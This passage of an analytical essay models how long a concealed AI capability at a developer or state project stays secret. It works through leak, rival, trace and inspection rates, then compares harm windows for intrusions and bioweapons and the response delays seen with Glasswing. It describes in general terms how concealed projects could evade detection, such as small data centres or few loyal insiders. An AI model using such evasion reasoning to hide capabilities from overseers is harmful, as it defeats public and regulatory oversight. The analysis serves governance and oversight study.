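Half of such secrets come out within 0.69/r years. The table uses invented rates for each route in Developer A's case to show how the calculation works.

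| Route | Events a year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 1.0 | The sixty employees produce one convincing public leak a year |
| Rivals | 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6 | Rivals find the capability twice a year and announce it 30% of the time |
| Traces | 0.1 | Chips and electricity rarely reveal what a model can do |
| Inspections | 0.3 | Outsiders seldom get to test the model |
| Total | 2.0 | |

If r is 2.0, the secret's median life is about four months. The secret has a 37% chance of lasting six months and a 14% chance of lasting a year.

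The leak rate assumed here favours the view that secrets come out. For sixty people, Grimes's highest value would give only about 0.015 leaks a year, and the rate implied by the Axios report would give about 0.14.

A state project that divides its work into sealed compartments, has no customers and admits no inspectors might have an r of 0.2. Its secret would then have a 90% chance of lasting six months and a median life of about 3.5 years. Even this rate may be too high for some states, since it implies only a 5% chance of a secret lasting fifteen years, as Biopreparat's did before Pasechnik defected. But Biopreparat may not be typical, since people remember it partly because its secret lasted so long.

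### Which premise carries the most weight

Changing one rate at a time shows how much Developer A's 37% chance of keeping the secret for six months depends on each.

| Rate changed | Chance if the rate is zero | Chance if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 61% | 22% |
| Rivals who announce | 50% | 27% |
| Inspections | 43% | 32% |
| Traces | 39% | 35% |

Leaks matter most in this example only because the assumed leak rate is so high. With Grimes's highest value for that rate, the secret would have a 60% chance of lasting six months, and rivals' announcements would make up about 60% of the remaining exposure rate.

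Whether rivals announced the capability could then matter more than anything Developer A's staff did. Even at the original leak rate, the secret would have only an 18% chance of lasting six months if every rival that found the capability announced it. If none did, the chance would be 50%, however many rivals had found it.

The result in this example depends most on the premise that somebody knows about the capability. If nobody at any developer had noticed it, the rates for leaks and announcements would both be zero, leaving an r of 0.4 and an 82% chance that the public would still not know after six months.

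### Why the rates change together

Tighter security can lower several rates at once. Suppose outsiders can't tell whether Developer A is careless, with an r of 3.8, or strict, with an r of 0.2, and think both equally likely. The average r is still 2.0, but the chance of the secret lasting six months rises from 37% to 53%, and the chance of it lasting two years rises from about 2% to 34%. The two-year chance is almost entirely due to the possibility that the company is strict.

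One way of uncovering a secret can also lead to another. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how intelligence agencies tipped off the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, before it investigated. An inspector who depends on tips adds little protection when nobody leaks the secret and it leaves no visible traces.

Rates change over time too. A developer usually gives more staff access to a model as its release approaches, which makes a leak more likely. If the rate at time s is r(s), the chance of surviving to time t becomes:

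exp(−∫₀ᵗ r(s) ds)

The integral adds up the exposure rate over the whole period, so a few risky weeks can matter more than several quiet months.

Secret software flaws are a rare chance to test the steady-rate assumption. Ablon and Bogart estimated that these flaws last 6.9 years on average. At a steady rate, a quarter of them would become public or stop working within 2.0 years, and a quarter would last more than 9.6 years. The actual figures were 1.51 and 9.5 years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017). The assumption therefore works well for the longest-lived flaws but underestimates how many become public or stop working early.

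It was also hard to predict which flaws would last. The Intercept (2017) reports that flaws were no more likely to disappear quickly if they were severe or in widely available programs. A developer that expects an important secret to come out sooner than a trivial one may be wrong.

Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* argues that many intelligence secrets that might once have lasted 25 years now come out much earlier. Its main example is the 2015 theft of personnel records on 22 million US government employees and their relatives. But thieves don't always publish the secrets they steal, and the atomic spies didn't, so more theft does not necessarily give the public more warning.

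A secret project may become harder to detect over time. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a project that first needed 45 megawatts would need less than 10 after about ten months. Chip records might still expose it, but hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner.

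Technology can also improve the search. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the chance of detecting a secret nuclear programme as:

1 / (1 + exp(−0.4x))

Here x measures how far detection technology is ahead of hiding technology. The chance of detection is 50% when x is 0, 90% when x is 5.5 and 10% when x is −5.5. The shape of this curve is an assumption, but it shows why a detection rate based on past inspections could mislead if AI made hiding or searching much easier.

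### The harm window

The harm window is how long a holder must use a concealed capability before exposure would no longer prevent the damage. The table compares some possible windows with the two exposure rates. The six-month window for building a successor is only an illustration.

| Use | Harm window | Still secret, Developer A | Still secret, state project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical network intrusion | 14 days | 93% | 99% |
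| Long spying operation | 122 days | 51% | 94% |
| Building a stronger successor | 6 months | 37% | 90% |
| Biological weapon | 3 years | 0.2% | 55% |

The first two windows come from investigations by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median intruder in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also 122 days for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false pretences. Many intruders probably needed less time than they had.

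An attack can do serious damage much sooner. Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and handing access to another group, which might encrypt the victim's files and demand a ransom. In 2022 the median time before this handover was more than eight hours. By 2025 it was 22 seconds, because the people who broke in had often installed the other group's tools already. Leaks or inspections could not plausibly be frequent enough to help a hospital in that time, so it would need to have prepared before the attack.

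Detecting the attack may not expose the capability either. Hugging Face noticed its intruder without knowing which model was responsible.

A biological weapon would probably take much longer, which leaves more time for the secret to come out, as the no-suppression argument predicts. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with millions of dollars to spend on weapons, began trying to make biological weapons in 1990 and was still failing in 1993. Trained scientists could be faster than this one incompetent group, so three years is far from a safe minimum.

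AI might shorten this time. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference easily explained by chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

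The trial used models from mid-2025, and much better ones have appeared since. It also tested novices, who may not know when a model's advice is wrong. The results are some evidence that a model that scores well on a written biology test does not immediately make someone dangerous, but they can't show how much time a model from December 2026 would save an expert.

A developer that uses a secret model to build a stronger successor benefits from the first day. If Developer A's secret came out in the fifth month, it would still have the code, experimental results and partly trained successor. By the seventh month, it might have replaced the secret model, so the public would learn about the old model and know nothing about the new one. Estimates of how long developers have models before the public learns of them range from weeks to nine months, so a six-month harm window is plausible.

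### Why the same delay hides more when progress is faster

Patel's point that the same delay can hide a growing gap in ability also applies to Developer A. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every T months, a lead of D months multiplies it by:

2^(D/T)

The median life of Developer A's secret is about 4.2 months. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a lead of that length means Developer A's AI can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rivals' can. The same lead would mean tasks 4.2 times as long if the doubling time fell to two months, and about 18 times as long if it fell to one month.

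If the doubling time fell from 4.7 months to two, keeping the hidden gap at 1.8 times would require secrets to come out after a median of about 1.8 months, which means raising the exposure rate from 2.0 to 4.7 a year. Reporting every three months might therefore be adequate at the slower pace of progress but much too slow at the faster one. Faster progress could also shorten the harm window, because a developer would need less time to build each successor.

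### From exposure to response

The calculations so far assume that exposure stops the harm immediately, but people still have to believe the warning and act on it. If they need d years to respond and the harm window is w years, exposure must come within w − d years. The chance that it comes too late is:

exp(−r(w − d))

If d is at least as long as w, exposure cannot prevent the damage, however high r is.

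Companies are slow to repair even flaws that attackers are already using. A Moody's report found a median repair time of 87 days for these flaws, compared with 107 days for flaws not known to be in use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026). Knowing that attackers are using a flaw seems to shorten the repair time by only about three weeks. The data come from February 2026, before Mythos Preview's announcement, so repair times may have changed.

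If the response takes 87 days, the chance that a warning about Developer A comes too late to stop a 122-day spying operation rises from 51% to 83%. Any warning during a 14-day attack would come too late. Network owners can take some precautions faster than they can repair software, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login or disconnecting an old machine. These precautions also work against flaws that nobody has found yet.

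Attackers usually respond faster. According to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026), the security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between the public disclosure of a serious flaw and its use in an attack, and 71% of the attacks it tracked began within a week. The figures cover 43 flaws that attackers used, not all disclosed flaws. Even so, this speed makes it risky to publish a list of flaws before anyone can fix them.

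A warning can create a lot of work, as Project Glasswing shows. Through this programme, Anthropic lets selected organisations use its models to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May, about six weeks after the launch, that the company had told open-source developers about an estimated 530 serious flaws and that the developers had fixed 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some developers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, but acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

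By November, Anthropic had counted 37,966 possible flaws, but its public register listed only 217 as fixed, 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, points to the shortage of people who can check the findings. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

The programme has achieved more than the figure of 217 reflects. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Organisations that control their own code can often fix flaws quickly, whereas much open-source software depends on a few volunteers.

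People may also disbelieve a public warning. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity writes that the lack of evidence at the launch made him wonder whether Glasswing was overhyped marketing. He found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws. The others may still have been dangerous, since the point of finding flaws first is to prevent attacks. But the developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has good reason to be sceptical of new reports, because he assessed 25 from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe security flaws.

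Sometimes outsiders cannot check a company's claims. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the figures and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. Anthropic's defence is that publishing details before users have installed the fixes would put them at risk. Both have a point, because the evidence that would convince a hospital to spend money might also help someone attack it. Independent testers could resolve this by examining the details and publishing a general verdict, if people trust the testers.

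People also ignore warnings that they believe. Detectify, a security company, studied 1,293 customers and found that public bodies had fixed only 8.3% of their serious flaws within 90 days of detection, compared with 46.2% for makers of consumer goods. According to Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026), old equipment, slow purchasing and systems that cannot easily go offline may explain the public bodies' low figure. Some organisations may also leave a flaw unfixed because the affected system is unimportant.

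Officials can have physical evidence and not use it. When Aum Shinrikyo sprayed a foul-smelling liquid from one of its buildings in 1993, neighbours complained and police took samples. Nobody tested them until after the cult's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The liquid apparently harmed no people, but the police couldn't have known that without a test.

Governments that know part of a secret may wait before acting on it. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, a paper highly critical of Western governments, argues that intelligence agencies missed the full scale of Iraq's programme but knew enough before the 1990 invasion of Kuwait to justify intervening. Hindsight makes such evidence look clearer than it was. Even so, a government that learned about Developer A's model might spend months deciding whether the danger justified a public warning.

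### Conditions for the argument

The table shows when each condition supports or weakens the no-suppression argument. The harm window affects every row. Conditions that usually expose a secret within a year may protect against a slow weapons project, but they don't protect against a two-week attack.

| Condition | The argument holds when | The argument fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Number of insiders | Thousands know, or a smaller group includes people who strongly object and have proof | A few dozen loyal people know |
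| Number of able rivals | Several rivals are close behind and use similar methods | The developer is far ahead or used an unusual method |
| Private value of silence | The holder needs customers, investors or public credit | Private use is worth more than an announcement |
| Correlation of motives | At least one finder has a reason to publish that the others lack | Every finder fears the same rivals, regulators or criminals |
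| Inspection rights | Outsiders can test unreleased models and promptly warn potential victims | The developer chooses what to show, or the findings stay confidential |
| Visible footprint | The secret is the existence of a large project | The project is small, or the secret is what a known developer's model can do |
| Whether anyone knows | Somebody has tested for the capability and understood the result | Nobody has looked, or all the tests share a blind spot |
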